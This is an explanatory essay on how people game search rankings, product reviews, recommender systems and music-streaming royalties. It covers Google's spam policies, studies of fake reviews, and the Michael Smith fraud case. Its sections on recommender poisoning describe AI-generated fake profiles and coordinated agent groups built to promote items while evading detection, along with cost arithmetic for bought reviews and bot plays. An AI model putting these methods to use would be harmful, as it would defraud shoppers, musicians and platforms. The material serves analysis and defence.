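In March 2024 Google announced three new spam policies. The first prohibits publishing large numbers of pages mainly to rank well, whether people or software write them. Google had previously had a rule against automatically generated spam, but it had become difficult to tell who or what had written a page, and the new rule depends on the purpose instead. The second policy covers people who buy a lapsed web address in order to inherit its links. Google later said that these and earlier efforts had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. That is the company's own measurement of its own success, so it deserves some caution. (Google applies separate rules to manipulation of its AI-generated answers.)

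The third policy covers *site reputation abuse*, which people in the search industry call "parasite SEO" (SEO is search engine optimisation, or getting pages to rank higher). A company places its content on a well-regarded site so that the content ranks higher than it would on the company's own site. One of Google's examples was payday-loan reviews on a trusted educational website. One would expect people to try this once link schemes become harder, because an established site already has the links and a newcomer can rent space on it.

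Google widened the policy in November 2024 to cover third-party content that exploits a site's reputation even if the host oversees it. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds FAQs For Site Reputation Abuse Policy Including Moving Content* (2024), "third-party" content includes work by freelancers and by a site's own users, but such work breaks the rule only if it is published to exploit the host's ranking.

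Enforcement relies on *manual actions*, penalties that a human reviewer applies to a particular site. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) addresses some attempts to avoid them. Moving the offending pages to another part of the same domain does not fix the problem and may lead to broader action against the site. If the owner instead hides the pages from the search engine, they must still explain this to Google in writing before the penalty can be lifted.

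Whether this counts as gaming depends partly on what the host adds. If a company moves a review unchanged from an unknown website to a newspaper's website, the review may rise from the fifth page of results to the first without being any better. But if the newspaper chose the reviewer, checked the claims and would lose readers by publishing bad reviews, its reputation is some evidence of the review's quality. A search engine can't easily observe how much checking took place, and a rule that disregards the host's oversight will also apply to some reviews that the newspaper did oversee.

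### The European Commission's inquiry

European publishers objected to Google's site reputation abuse policy, which Google began enforcing in the United States in May 2024 and in Europe in January 2025 (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe*, 2025). Sponsored sections, affiliate reviews (which earn a commission when a reader buys the product) and commercial partnerships are ordinary sources of income for news organisations. A manual action by Google could remove one of these from search almost overnight (Stanciuc, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, 2026).

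The European Commission opened an investigation into Google on 13 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires Google Search to give publishers access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A spokesperson said the Commission suspected Google of applying the policy to news content in a "non-justified way", according to Euronews' *Brussels to probe Google for allegedly demoting news in search results* (2025). SBC News' *Google hit with EU probe over suspected demoting of news sites* (2025) reports that the Commission aimed to finish within 12 months and stressed that opening a case was not a finding of wrongdoing. Google called the investigation misguided.

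A company that breaches the DMA can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. By May 2026 Google had offered changes to its Search spam policy, and the Commission was asking interested parties for their views, as Reuters reported in *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026).

Google announced the outcome on 28 August. Since 30 August, manual actions under the policy have affected results only for people searching from outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) adds that Google may treat the affected section of a site separately, so that over time it ranks independently of the rest. Site owners can still ask Google to reconsider a manual action, and eligible sites can then take the dispute to mediation.

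Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, welcoming "the repeal of this policy", while Google wrote that it was "adjusting our enforcement approach". Google's description seems more accurate, because a section that ranks independently has still lost the host's reputation, which is the advantage the policy was meant to take away. European publishers escape only the additional penalty. If the separation works as described, it may be the better remedy, because a good review on a newspaper's site could still rank well on its own merits.

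The Commission said in August that it would monitor how Google applied the new arrangement. Reuters did not report that the Commission had closed the case. In early November 2026, near the end of the Commission's 12 months, Google was emailing site owners that past manual actions no longer affected European results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Email Notifications For Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions No Longer Impact* (2026).

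In the inquiry, an outside body questioned Google's definition of gaming, and Google changed the consequences for users in 30 countries. This partly addresses the complaint by Petre and her colleagues that platforms alone decide what counts as gaming. Google objects that an overly broad reading of the DMA could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results. Researchers could test that claim, since the same page can now rank differently in Paris and New York. If Google is right, low-quality commercial pages on respected sites should become more common in European results than elsewhere, though researchers would have to allow for differences in language and sites.

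### Have the results got worse?

Complaints that spam was ruining Google's results were common by the early 2020s, but most of the evidence was anecdotal. Janek Bevendorff, Matti Wiegmann, Martin Potthast and Benno Stein tried to measure the problem in *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024). They tracked the results that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo returned for 7,392 product review queries over a year. They chose reviews because many reviewers earn affiliate commissions, which gives them a reason to mass-produce pages and push them up the ranking.

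Only a small share of product reviews on the web contained affiliate links, but most of the reviews in the search results did. The researchers estimated the share on the web by running a basic retrieval system on a large collection of web pages. Higher-ranked pages also tended to show more signs of search optimisation and to have simpler, more repetitive text. Google's updates during the year reduced spam, but mostly for a short time.

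A page with affiliate links is not necessarily spam. A careful reviewer who buys and tests twenty vacuum cleaners may need the links to pay for them, and may also be better at search optimisation than a hobbyist. The researchers inferred quality from features of the text and did not ask people whether the pages had helped them choose a product, so the study is better evidence of how commercial the top results were than of how bad they were. They acknowledged that the line between harmless content and spam was becoming blurred.

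Google replied that the study looked only at product reviews and did not reflect the quality of search across billions of daily queries. It also pointed out that the study itself found Google had improved over the year and did better than the other engines. Both points are fair, but neither explains why affiliate pages were so much more common in the results than on the web as a whole.

The study appeared in January 2024, before the new spam policies, so it can't show whether they worked. Repeating it with the same queries would be a better test than Google's figure of 45%, because Google did not choose the study's queries or its definition of low quality. Google has since released another spam update, which began rolling out in September 2026 and finished in October, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026).

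### When honest authors adapt

Search results can also get worse without any spam. Tennenholtz and Kurland give the example of a publisher whose page covers a popular subject but also contains information that exists nowhere else. A search engine may reasonably rank this page below more focused ones for the popular subject, since most people prefer not to hunt through a long document. The publisher then deletes the unique information to gain a few places. People who search for that information can no longer find it, although the publisher broke no rule and the page became a better answer to the popular query.

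Nearly all search engines rank pages by their estimated probability of being relevant to the query, which is known as the *probability ranking principle*. Under certain assumptions, this is the best possible ordering of a fixed set of pages, but in practice the pages change because authors choose what to write based on what ranks well.

Tennenholtz and Kurland illustrate the problem with an example in which two authors each write about one of two topics. 100 people search for topic A and 90 for topic B. One author is an all-rounder whose pages have a quality of 1 on either topic. The other is a specialist whose pages have a quality of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B. (Their version uses an arbitrarily small number, ε, for these gaps, which are set to 0.1 here.) For each topic, the engine ranks the better page first. An author whose page comes first earns its quality times the number of people who search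 for the topic.

The all-rounder always comes first, so they would earn 100 by writing about A or 90 by writing about B, and they choose A. The specialist would come second on A and earn nothing, so they write about B and earn 0.1 × 90 = 9.

| Who writes what | Quality on A | Quality on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder on A, specialist on B | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| All-rounder on B, specialist on A | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |

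Readers would be much better off with the second arrangement, but the all-rounder would lose 10 by switching. In game theory, the *price of anarchy* is the best achievable total divided by the worst total at which nobody wants to switch. Here it is 1.9/1.1, or about 1.7, and approaches 2 as the gaps shrink. Although the engine ranked every page correctly, readers got little more than half of what the two authors could have given them.

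Adding some randomness to the ranking can help. Suppose that when two pages are nearly equal in quality, the engine puts the slightly worse one first in a fifth of searches. If both authors write about A, the all-rounder now earns only 80 and could earn 90 by moving to B. The specialist earns 18 by competing on A, more than the 9 available on B. The authors therefore settle into the better arrangement, with one page on each topic, and the engine never has to show anyone the worse page first.

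Randomness works well here because the all-rounder can write about another topic instead. If there were only one topic, a fifth of readers would simply get the worse page. Randomness would also give some traffic to a spammer whose page scored almost as well as an honest one. Tennenholtz and Kurland found that the usual ranking is already optimal if every page covers a single topic and all authors write equally well about everything. It falls short when authors have different strengths or can cover several topics in one page, as is true of most of the web. Their model leaves out a good deal, since it assumes that authors know how many people search for each topic, that users look only at the first result, and that authors benefit from a page to the same extent that it satisfies users.

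The researchers also proved that, in their model, it is worthwhile for an author who does not know the ranking function to make a page more like pages that had ranked highly. They then ran a ranking competition in a university class. Students wrote plain-text documents for given queries and saw the ranking and the competing documents after each round. Those whose documents won many rounds received bonus points towards their course grade.

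As the theory predicted, the students made their documents more similar to earlier winners. The competition was small and involved only text, so it did not test the effects of links or money. Still, the students had about as much information as a website owner has, and copying the winner needs no technical skill. Copying can improve a page if the winner won by being clear and accurate, but it also spreads whatever the engine overrated and gives readers many similar results.

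## How are product ratings and recommendations gamed?

Online shops and travel sites rank products largely by what customers say about them, and streaming services recommend films that similar viewers liked. Sellers who want to game these systems therefore have to fake customer activity. In February 2004, an error on Amazon's Canadian site revealed the identities of its book reviewers, some of whom were the books' own authors and publishers. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) recount this in *Promotional Reviews*, a study of fake hotel reviews.

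### How bought reviews move a rating

Suppose a product has 20 reviews that average 3.8 stars. If the seller buys ten five-star reviews, the average rises to 4.2. The same purchase would raise the average much less for a product with many more reviews.

| Honest reviews, averaging 3.8 | Average after ten bought reviews | Bought reviews needed to reach 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.20 | 10 |
| 200 | 3.86 | 100 |
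| 2,000 | 3.81 | 1,000 |

Raising the average of n reviews from R to T takes n(T − R)/(5 − T) additional five-star reviews. That number rises steeply as T approaches 5. A product with 20 reviews averaging 3.8 would need 28 bought five-star reviews to reach 4.5.

Lowering a rival's rating takes fewer fake reviews than raising one's own. If a product averages 4.2 stars, a five-star review is 0.8 above the average, while a one-star review is 3.2 below it. The rival needs four five-star reviews to make up for each false one-star review.

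A higher rating can also start a cycle of rising sales. If a shop ranks products partly by ratings and sales, a better rating moves the product up the page, more people see it and buy it, and the extra sales move it up again. Suppose each extra sale leads to another half a sale on average. A seller who generates ten sales by cheating then ends up with 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or 20 in total. More generally, if each sale leads to k more and k is less than 1, the total is 1/(1 − k) times the number of sales generated by cheating, and the effect fades when the cheating stops. If k were 1 or more, cheating once would keep the product climbing until something else stopped it. Whether bought reviews give a product a lasting or temporary boost therefore depends on k.

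### Who fakes hotel and restaurant reviews?

People who write fake reviews try to make them look real, so researchers can't simply count them. Mayzlin and colleagues instead compared two travel sites with different rules. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. In October 2011, the researchers collected the reviews of 2,931 hotels in medium-sized American cities from both sites.

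Hotels averaged 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, but the two sites may attract different travellers, so the gap alone is weak evidence of cheating. The researchers therefore tested whether the gap varied with a hotel's motive to cheat. They expected small owners to cheat more, because a fake review helps only one hotel, while getting caught can damage every hotel in the group. For example, after an executive at an Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews from other hotels in the same group.

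The share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, minus the share on Expedia, was 2.4 percentage points higher for independent hotels than for chain hotels. It was also 3.1 points higher for hotels with a small owner than for those whose owner had several properties. Together, these differences equal about seven of the average hotel's 120 TripAdvisor reviews.

Hotels also seem to have posted fake negative reviews of their neighbours. A hotel with an independent, small-owner hotel within half a kilometre had about six more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor than an isolated hotel would have had. The effect was smaller if the neighbour's owner had several hotels.

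The result for neighbours is the more convincing of the two. The extra five-star reviews for independent hotels could be genuine, because TripAdvisor's users may like those hotels more than Expedia's users do. But it is hard to see why guests would dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door, especially mainly on TripAdvisor. Neither result gives an overall rate of faking, because the method detects only differences between types of hotel and would miss fake reviews that every hotel posted in equal numbers.

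Yelp's software filters out reviews that it flags as suspicious. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) used the filtered restaurant reviews as a proxy for fraud. About 16% of restaurant reviews were filtered. Filtered reviews were more common for restaurants with low ratings, independent restaurants, and restaurants with a larger number of close competitors.

The filter removed 16% of reviews, but the share that were fake could be lower or higher. If the filter caught 80% of fake reviews and wrongly removed 10% of honest ones, about 9% of reviews were fake. If it caught half the fakes and removed only 2% of honest reviews, about 29% were fake. The comparisons between restaurants are more reliable, if the filter makes similar mistakes for all of them. They also match the hotel study's finding that independent businesses, which have no famous brand to attract customers, are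 more likely to cheat.

### What happens after a seller buys reviews?

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) found sellers buying reviews in private Facebook groups, whereas the previous two studies did not observe any purchases. The groups were easy to find by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". In 2020, about 23 groups were active on an average day, with around 16,000 members each, although many people probably belonged to more than one.

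A recruited reviewer searches Amazon for keywords that the seller supplies, then finds and buys the product. About ten days later, the reviewer posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds the price through PayPal. For roughly 15% of the products, the seller also offered the reviewer an extra payment, which averaged $6.24. Amazon labels the review a "Verified Purchase" because the reviewer did buy the product. Expedia's rule that only customers can post reviews is therefore a much weaker safeguard when the seller refunds the purchase. The purchase also counts as a sale, so the deal raises the product's sales figures as well as its rating.

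Research assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. Most did not look bad or brand-new. They averaged 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, though earlier campaigns may have raised their ratings. Only 17 were in their first week on Amazon when recruiting began.

The number of new reviews per week nearly doubled once recruiting began, and the average of each week's new ratings rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars. Estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week, and the products moved up in search results. But many sellers also cut their prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so the reviews may not have caused all of these changes.

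To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020. Sellers who had started recruiting reviewers around then paid for reviews but gained few or none. The researchers compared 74 of these sellers' products with 1,307 whose sellers had started at other times, matched on features such as age and number of reviews.

The comparison used Amazon's sales rank, in which 1 is the best-selling product. Products that kept their bought reviews ended up with a sales rank about 31% lower than that of the unlucky products, so they sold better. (The paper's text gives the fall as 45.5%, but that is how much higher the unlucky products' rank was.) Part of this gap arose because the unlucky products' rank worsened. The others' rank fell by a net 16% or so.

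The deletion coincided with the start of the Covid-19 lockdowns in the United States, which weakens the evidence. The researchers adjusted for events that affected all products in a given week, but the lockdowns may have affected some products more than others. They found no such gap when they repeated the analysis as if the deletion had happened four weeks earlier or later. Since the later date also fell during the lockdowns, this is some evidence that the lockdowns didn't cause the gap.

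Sales fell after recruiting ended, even for new products, so k in the earlier example appears to be less than 1. But search position stayed better for at least two months, which suggests that sales fell because ratings got worse rather than because fewer people saw the products.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews. It seems to have chosen them reasonably well, since the deleted reviews had more stars and more photographs than the rest. But the median deletion came 53 days after the review was posted, and half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less, so sellers had usually benefited before Amazon acted.

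### Are bought reviews just advertising?

Fake reviews could in theory help shoppers. A good new product may fail because nobody wants to be the first to buy it, and a few fake reviews might bring in customers who then leave honest praise. The economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas showed in 2006 that, under some conditions, sellers of better products would buy more fake reviews, which would make ratings more informative. Mayzlin's model from the same year predicted that sellers of worse products would buy more.

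He and colleagues tested this by following ratings after the recruiting stopped. If the products were good, honest buyers should have kept rating them highly, but the share of one-star reviews rose substantially. Two months after recruiting ended, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star for products that had been on Amazon for fewer than 60 days when recruiting began.

Some of that rise is automatic. If one in ten honest reviews gives one star, adding an equal number of bought five-star reviews cuts the one-star share to one in twenty, and the share returns to one in ten when the buying stops. But dilution alone can't explain why average ratings ended up lower than when recruiting began. Some buyers may have given one star to correct an inflated average rather than to describe the product. Even so, the evidence favours Mayzlin's prediction, and it is strongest against the idea that bought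 reviews mainly help good newcomers.

Fake reviews also cost less for lower-quality products, because these are cheaper to make. He et al. compare two products that sell for $25, a lower-quality one that costs $15 to make and a higher-quality one that costs $20. For each fake review, the seller gives away a product and loses about $4.37 to sales tax, PayPal fees and Amazon's 8% commission, so the review costs about $19.37 for the worse product and $24.37 for the better one.

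| | Cheaper product | Better product |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| Full cost of one fake review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
| Profit on one genuine sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Extra sales needed to break even | 2.4 | 8.1 |

This is the problem that Frankel and Kartik's model describes, in which gaming is cheaper for some parties than for others and the ranking comes out in the wrong order. The calculation assumes that the cheaper product is the worse one, and it leaves out the risk of punishment. Cost also helps explain why fake reviews on Amazon are mostly positive, whereas hotels appear to have attacked each other on TripAdvisor. A hotel could post a false review of a neighbour on TripAdvisor for free, but an Amazon seller who wants to post a verified negative review of a rival has to buy the rival's product at full price.

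### How false profiles steer recommendations

Everyone sees the same star rating for a product, but many recommendations depend on the user. *Collaborative filtering* recommends items to a user based on the ratings or behaviour of similar users. To game it, an attacker has to create fake users who resemble real ones.

Suppose a system predicts a viewer's rating of a film by averaging the ratings of the people whose tastes are most like the viewer's. Four such people have given the film 2, 3, 3 and 2 stars, so the prediction is 2.5. An attacker adds six accounts that rate other films much as the viewer does but give this film five stars. If the system counts all six as similar to the viewer, the prediction becomes (10 + 30)/10, or 4. Each of these accounts is a *Sybil*, one of many false identities controlled by a single party.

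Lam and Riedl (2004) studied attacks of this kind in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, using film ratings. They added between 25 and 100 false users to a recommender. In the simplest version, each false user gave the target film an extreme rating and rated every other film at random, around an average of 3.6. The false users rated every film because the system gave less weight to matches between users who had rated few of the same films.

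They tested one algorithm that looks for similar users and another that looks for similar items, because they suspected the two would react differently to attacks. They also considered predicted ratings separately from recommendations. If a viewer looks only at the first ten films on a list, moving a film from 500th to 300th place doesn't change what they see. An attack can therefore change many predicted ratings without getting a film recommended to anyone.

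Lam and Riedl also doubted that operators would notice an attack. Operators commonly check a recommender by its average error over all items. If an attack shifts the predictions for one film in a catalogue of 3,000 by 1.5 stars, the average error changes by at most 0.0005. They concluded from their experiments that operators needed new ways to detect attacks. They also describe a separate experiment, which found that people tend to rate films closer to the rating the system predicted. A successful attack can therefore produce honest ratings that support it, much as bought reviews lead to real sales.

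Later attacks were designed to look more like normal user activity. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a move from simple hand-made profiles to more sophisticated ones, including profiles that link the target item to popular items. In *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (2025), Qiao and Yin generated fake users with a diffusion model, the kind of AI often used to make images. In tests on three datasets and five recommenders, these users promoted the target item more strongly than earlier attacks did and were harder to detect.

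Some attackers' tools now generate review text as well as ratings, which makes their false profiles more realistic (*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, 2025). In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Vo and Nguyen (2026) used a coordinating AI agent to direct a group of other agents, which changed roles during the attack. They report that this promoted items more strongly than earlier methods did with the same number of false profiles or other resources, and disturbed other recommendations less. A defence that looks for isolated false accounts may therefore miss a coordinated campaign.

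### Would these attacks work on a real platform?

Attacks that succeed on a stored dataset may fail on a live service. *Spattack* (2025) objects that some earlier attacks assumed access to all or much of users' activity history, which is often unrealistic. "Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation", by contrast, calls recommenders highly vulnerable because their training data are usually public. Both can be right, because some systems expose more data than others. Anyone can read the reviews in a shop, but outsiders normally can't see which videos people abandoned halfway through.

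Larger platforms can also be harder to attack. An attack that needs false accounts equal to 1% of all users takes 60 accounts on a test dataset with 6,000 users, but a million on a platform with 100 million. An attacker who wants to reach only the fans of one type of product may need far fewer. Lam and Riedl noted that tests to keep out automated users raise the cost of each account, and identity checks can raise it further. A live platform can also delete accounts or change its algorithm during the attack, which experiments on a stored dataset don't capture.

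Live platforms are still vulnerable. "Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation" cites earlier experiments that successfully attacked YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp. Amazon's slow deletions also show that a platform may react only after a campaign has finished. The recent results are good evidence that detection methods have weaknesses, but they provide little evidence of how often anyone exploits them.

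### How common are fake reviews now?

Platforms report removing large numbers of reviews. Amazon, for example, said it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024. This count shows that many people try to post fake reviews, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many reviews people submitted and how many fakes got through. If a platform removed 10 million of 100 million reviews one year and 12 million of 150 million the next, removals would have risen by a fifth while the share removed fell from 10% to 8%. A higher count can also mean better detection rather than more cheating.

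Language models have made false text cheaper, but the effect depends on what else a fake review requires. On Amazon, most of the cost in the Facebook groups was the product itself, so free text would save a seller little. On a site where anyone can post, writing is most of the work. (Sellers can also write product descriptions to influence AI assistants, which doesn't require a false customer.)

Machine-written text also weakens some methods of detection. In 2011 researchers paid people to write fake hotel reviews and found that real reviews were more specific about the layout of rooms. Mayzlin and colleagues pointed out that these writers had never visited the hotels, so this difference might not help detect a fake review by a hotel's own employee. A language model given the hotel's description could also produce such details, so evidence about who paid whom should stay useful for longer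 than evidence from writing style.

### What the law prohibits

Authorities acted against deceptive reviews before there were rules specifically about them. In 2012 the British advertising regulator told TripAdvisor to stop claiming that all its reviews were honest and came from real travellers. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against a weight-loss supplement seller that had bought fake Amazon reviews.

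The FTC adopted a rule on fake reviews in August 2024, and it took effect that October. It prohibits creating, selling or knowingly buying fake reviews, including AI-generated reviews in the name of people who don't exist. It also prohibits paying for a review on condition that it is positive, which was the deal offered in the Facebook groups. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation on businesses that knowingly break the rule.

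Even rare penalties of that size could make fake reviews unprofitable. If a fake review of the cheaper $25 product brings in five extra sales, the seller earns $40 from them, or about $21 after the cost of the review. A one in 2,400 chance of a $50,000 penalty would cancel that profit. But this deterrent only works if the seller is within reach of an American court. He and colleagues found trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of their products, and 84% of those products came from sellers in mainland China.

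Under the United Kingdom's ban, in force since April 2025, businesses may not post or commission fake reviews, and sites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover without first going to court. In 2025, Google and Amazon both gave the CMA formal undertakings to do more against fake reviews, following investigations that began under older consumer law. Making platforms responsible gets around the problem of distant sellers, because a platform can remove or demote a product wherever its seller lives. A study by He and colleagues found little sign that Amazon was demoting products whose sellers had recruited fake reviewers, and the products kept their higher search positions long after the recruiting stopped.

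## How are the systems that share out royalties and gig work gamed?

A seller who buys fake reviews makes money only if real shoppers then buy the product. Music streaming services, however, pay for the plays themselves, so someone who fakes plays can earn royalties even if no real listener ever finds the songs. Taxi and delivery apps also reward people directly for what the app can observe, such as how close a courier's phone is to a depot.

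### Why fake plays can pay

Most streaming services pay royalties out of a shared pool instead of paying a fixed price per play. *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), a U.S. Department of Justice indictment for streaming fraud, explains that services generally put a percentage of their revenue into the pool and that each song's owners receive a share in proportion to its plays. (Songwriters and recording artists have separate pools, which the example below combines.) The number of plays is used as a measure of how much people listen to the music.

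Suppose one month's pool is $10 million and there are 2 billion plays, so each play earns half a cent. Spotify and similar services count a play once it has lasted 30 seconds. An account that moves to a new song every 30 seconds, around the clock, can register 86,400 plays in 30 days. Those plays earn $432 for whoever owns the songs, while the subscription might cost $10.

The return depends on how the service divides the money. The last row of the table assumes the service passes on 70% of each fee.

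| How the service pays | Royalties from the account | Result after the $10 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Every play counts | $432 | $422 profit |
| Only an account's first 1,000 plays count | $5 | $5 loss |
| Each subscriber's fee goes only to the artists that subscriber plays | $7 | $3 loss |

Either change would make this account unprofitable, though both would also affect what honest artists earn. Neither would stop someone who used stolen accounts and paid no subscriptions.

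Under the pooled system, the money comes from other musicians. A thousand such accounts would add 86.4 million plays and lower the value of each play by about 4%. Their owner would pay $10,000 in subscriptions and collect around $414,000, while an artist with a million real plays would receive about $4,800 instead of $5,000. The artist would struggle to notice the loss, because the rate per play varies anyway.

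A pool also differs from a ranking in that nobody has to reach the top to earn money. If a thousand obscure songs get a thousand plays each, together they earn as much as one song with a million.

### The Michael Smith case

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used this fact to collect royalties from 2017 to 2024. In October 2017 he emailed himself a breakdown of the operation, which the U.S. Department of Justice quotes in its indictment. He had 52 cloud-computing accounts, each running 20 fake listeners, and each listener could play about 636 songs a day. That came to 661,440 plays a day. At his estimate of half a cent per play, those plays would earn $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

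At 636 songs a day, each account played one every 136 seconds, so the bots seem to have played a good part of each song instead of skipping after 30 seconds. Each account would have earned about $95 a month, far less than the theoretical $432 but still many times its cost. Smith usually bought family plans, which are cheaper per user.

At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts, all of them Sybils. He bought email addresses in bulk, paid people to register the accounts under invented names, and got debit cards by claiming that the invented people worked for his company. He logged the accounts in through different private networks to hide that they all operated from his home.

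His main difficulty was finding enough songs, because streaming services looked for suspicious activity on individual tracks. In May 2019 he complained to an associate that a song "comes down" if it gets too many plays. From 2018 he worked with the head of an AI music company, who supplied thousands of songs a week and eventually hundreds of thousands in total. These songs were cheap, but he still had to pay for the listeners. Smith gave the songs randomly generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to made-up artists such as "Calm Knuckles".

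A billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs would average at least 10,000 plays per song, not the couple given in the indictment. Over several years, even that many plays might not have made a song stand out.

Sources differ on how much Smith made. He claimed in February 2024 that he had received 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or 0.3 cents per play. The indictment alleged that he fraudulently obtained more than $10 million. By the time of his sentencing, prosecutors put the total at just over $8 million, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026). NDTV Profit's *The $8 Million Beat*, citing the US Attorney's Office, gives the exact forfeiture as $8,091,843.64. The lowest figure is the safest to use because it matches the amount the court ordered him to forfeit.

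Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). The department described the case as its first criminal prosecution for AI-assisted streaming fraud.

According to prosecutors, Smith's songs received about 81 million plays from family plans on YouTube Music in April 2023, while Taylor Swift's whole catalogue received 9.3 million. The comparison overstates the gap in total plays, because Smith's bots were concentrated on family plans and Swift's listeners also used other plans and services. Still, it shows that a high play count is weak evidence of a large audience when one person controls the accounts.

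The defence asked for probation and argued that the loss to each artist was negligible, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?* The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that every fake play had diluted the value of every real one in the same period. Both claims can be true, because a loss of $8 million over seven years is small once it is divided among all the musicians on several large services. But a loss that small also gives no individual musician much reason to investigate, so it is a weak argument for leniency.

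### How much streaming fraud involves AI music?

Generating songs has become much easier since Smith began. Deezer, a French streaming service, has used software since January 2025 to detect tracks made entirely by AI. These tracks made up roughly 10% of daily uploads that month and 44% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the share passed half on peak days in June, at about 90,000 tracks a day.

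These tracks account for only 1–3% of plays on Deezer, and the company classed up to 85% of those plays as fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. It removes fraudulent plays from the royalty pool. The figures are Deezer's own, and it has a commercial interest in them because it sells its detector to other music companies.

Even if the figures are right, most fake plays on Deezer probably don't involve fully AI-generated music. If AI tracks received 3% of plays in 2025 and 85% of those were fake, the fake ones made up about 2.6% of all plays, or roughly a third of the 8% that were fraudulent. If AI tracks received only 1% of plays, they accounted for about a tenth of the fraud. Bots can play songs made by people just as easily, and musicians who want to look popular have a reason to buy plays for their own work.

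Deezer also says that people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud, but its figures don't establish this. A few operators with many bots could produce most of the plays of AI tracks, while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that nobody hears. Deezer's plan to delete AI tracks that have gone six months without a play suggests that there are many such songs.

The company's own policy of keeping AI tracks out of recommendations also raises the fraudulent share of their plays. Suppose these tracks receive 85 fake plays for every 15 real ones. If recommendations brought in 45 more real plays, the fraudulent share would fall from 85% to 59% with the same number of bots.

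Some people have AI-generated music in their playlists, whether or not they know it, so bots are probably not the only ones playing it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. That share includes people with only one such track.

Industry executives estimate that nearly 10% of all plays are fraudulent (Singh, 2026, *How AI-generated music is emerging as a threat to streaming royalties*). That is close to Deezer's 8%, but both figures leave out fraud that looks entirely like normal listening, unless they include a guess at how much there is.

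### Checks before the music reaches the service

Streaming companies and distributors, which deliver musicians' songs to the streaming services, suspected Smith long before his indictment. In March 2018 one distributor warned him about suspicious activity on a song, and that October it planned to remove his releases after several services had reported abuse. In March 2019 a streaming service told another distributor that it believed he was committing fraud. Smith denied everything and continued for years. In March 2023 he assured a third distributor that he would not fake plays.

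The International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), which represents record companies, launched the Streaming Integrity Initiative on 14 September 2026. Under its terms, set out in Engadget's *Music distributors agree to new anti-fraud measures*, participating distributors commit to:

- verify customers' identities and their rights to the music
- vet content for infringement, fraud and AI-related risks
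- investigate suspected fraud and act against repeat offenders
- share intelligence with other companies where the law allows
- measure how well their anti-fraud systems work and keep improving them

The initiative focuses on distributors because they can spot suspicious material before it reaches a streaming service, as Exame's *Sony, Universal e Warner se unem em ação contra fraude no streaming* (2026) explains. Its supporters include the three largest record companies and the distributors CD Baby and RouteNote.

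Sharing intelligence looks like the most useful commitment for a case like Smith's, since one distributor could have warned the next. But *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams* (Houghton, 2026) reports that some key distributors had not signed up by mid-September, and a fraudster can choose one of those. Identity checks would probably have helped less, because Smith answered his distributors' complaints himself, and the false identities that earned the money were listeners, who sign up with the streaming service and not with a distributor.

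### Songs written for the count

Musicians can also raise their play counts without bots. In 2014 the American band Vulfpeck released *Sleepify*, an album of ten silent tracks, each just over 30 seconds long, and asked fans to play it on repeat overnight. It earned the band about $20,000 before Spotify removed it. Real fans chose to play the album, so this was further from fraud than Smith's scheme, but it was still gaming because the plays didn't reflect any listening.

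Shorter songs are a less obvious case of gaming. At half a cent per play, an hour of listening earns a musician 7.5 cents if the songs are four minutes long and 10 cents, a third more, if they are three minutes long. If every musician shortens their songs, the advantage disappears because the same pool of royalties is divided among more plays. The 30-second rule also gives songwriters a reason to put the chorus earlier, before an impatient listener skips.

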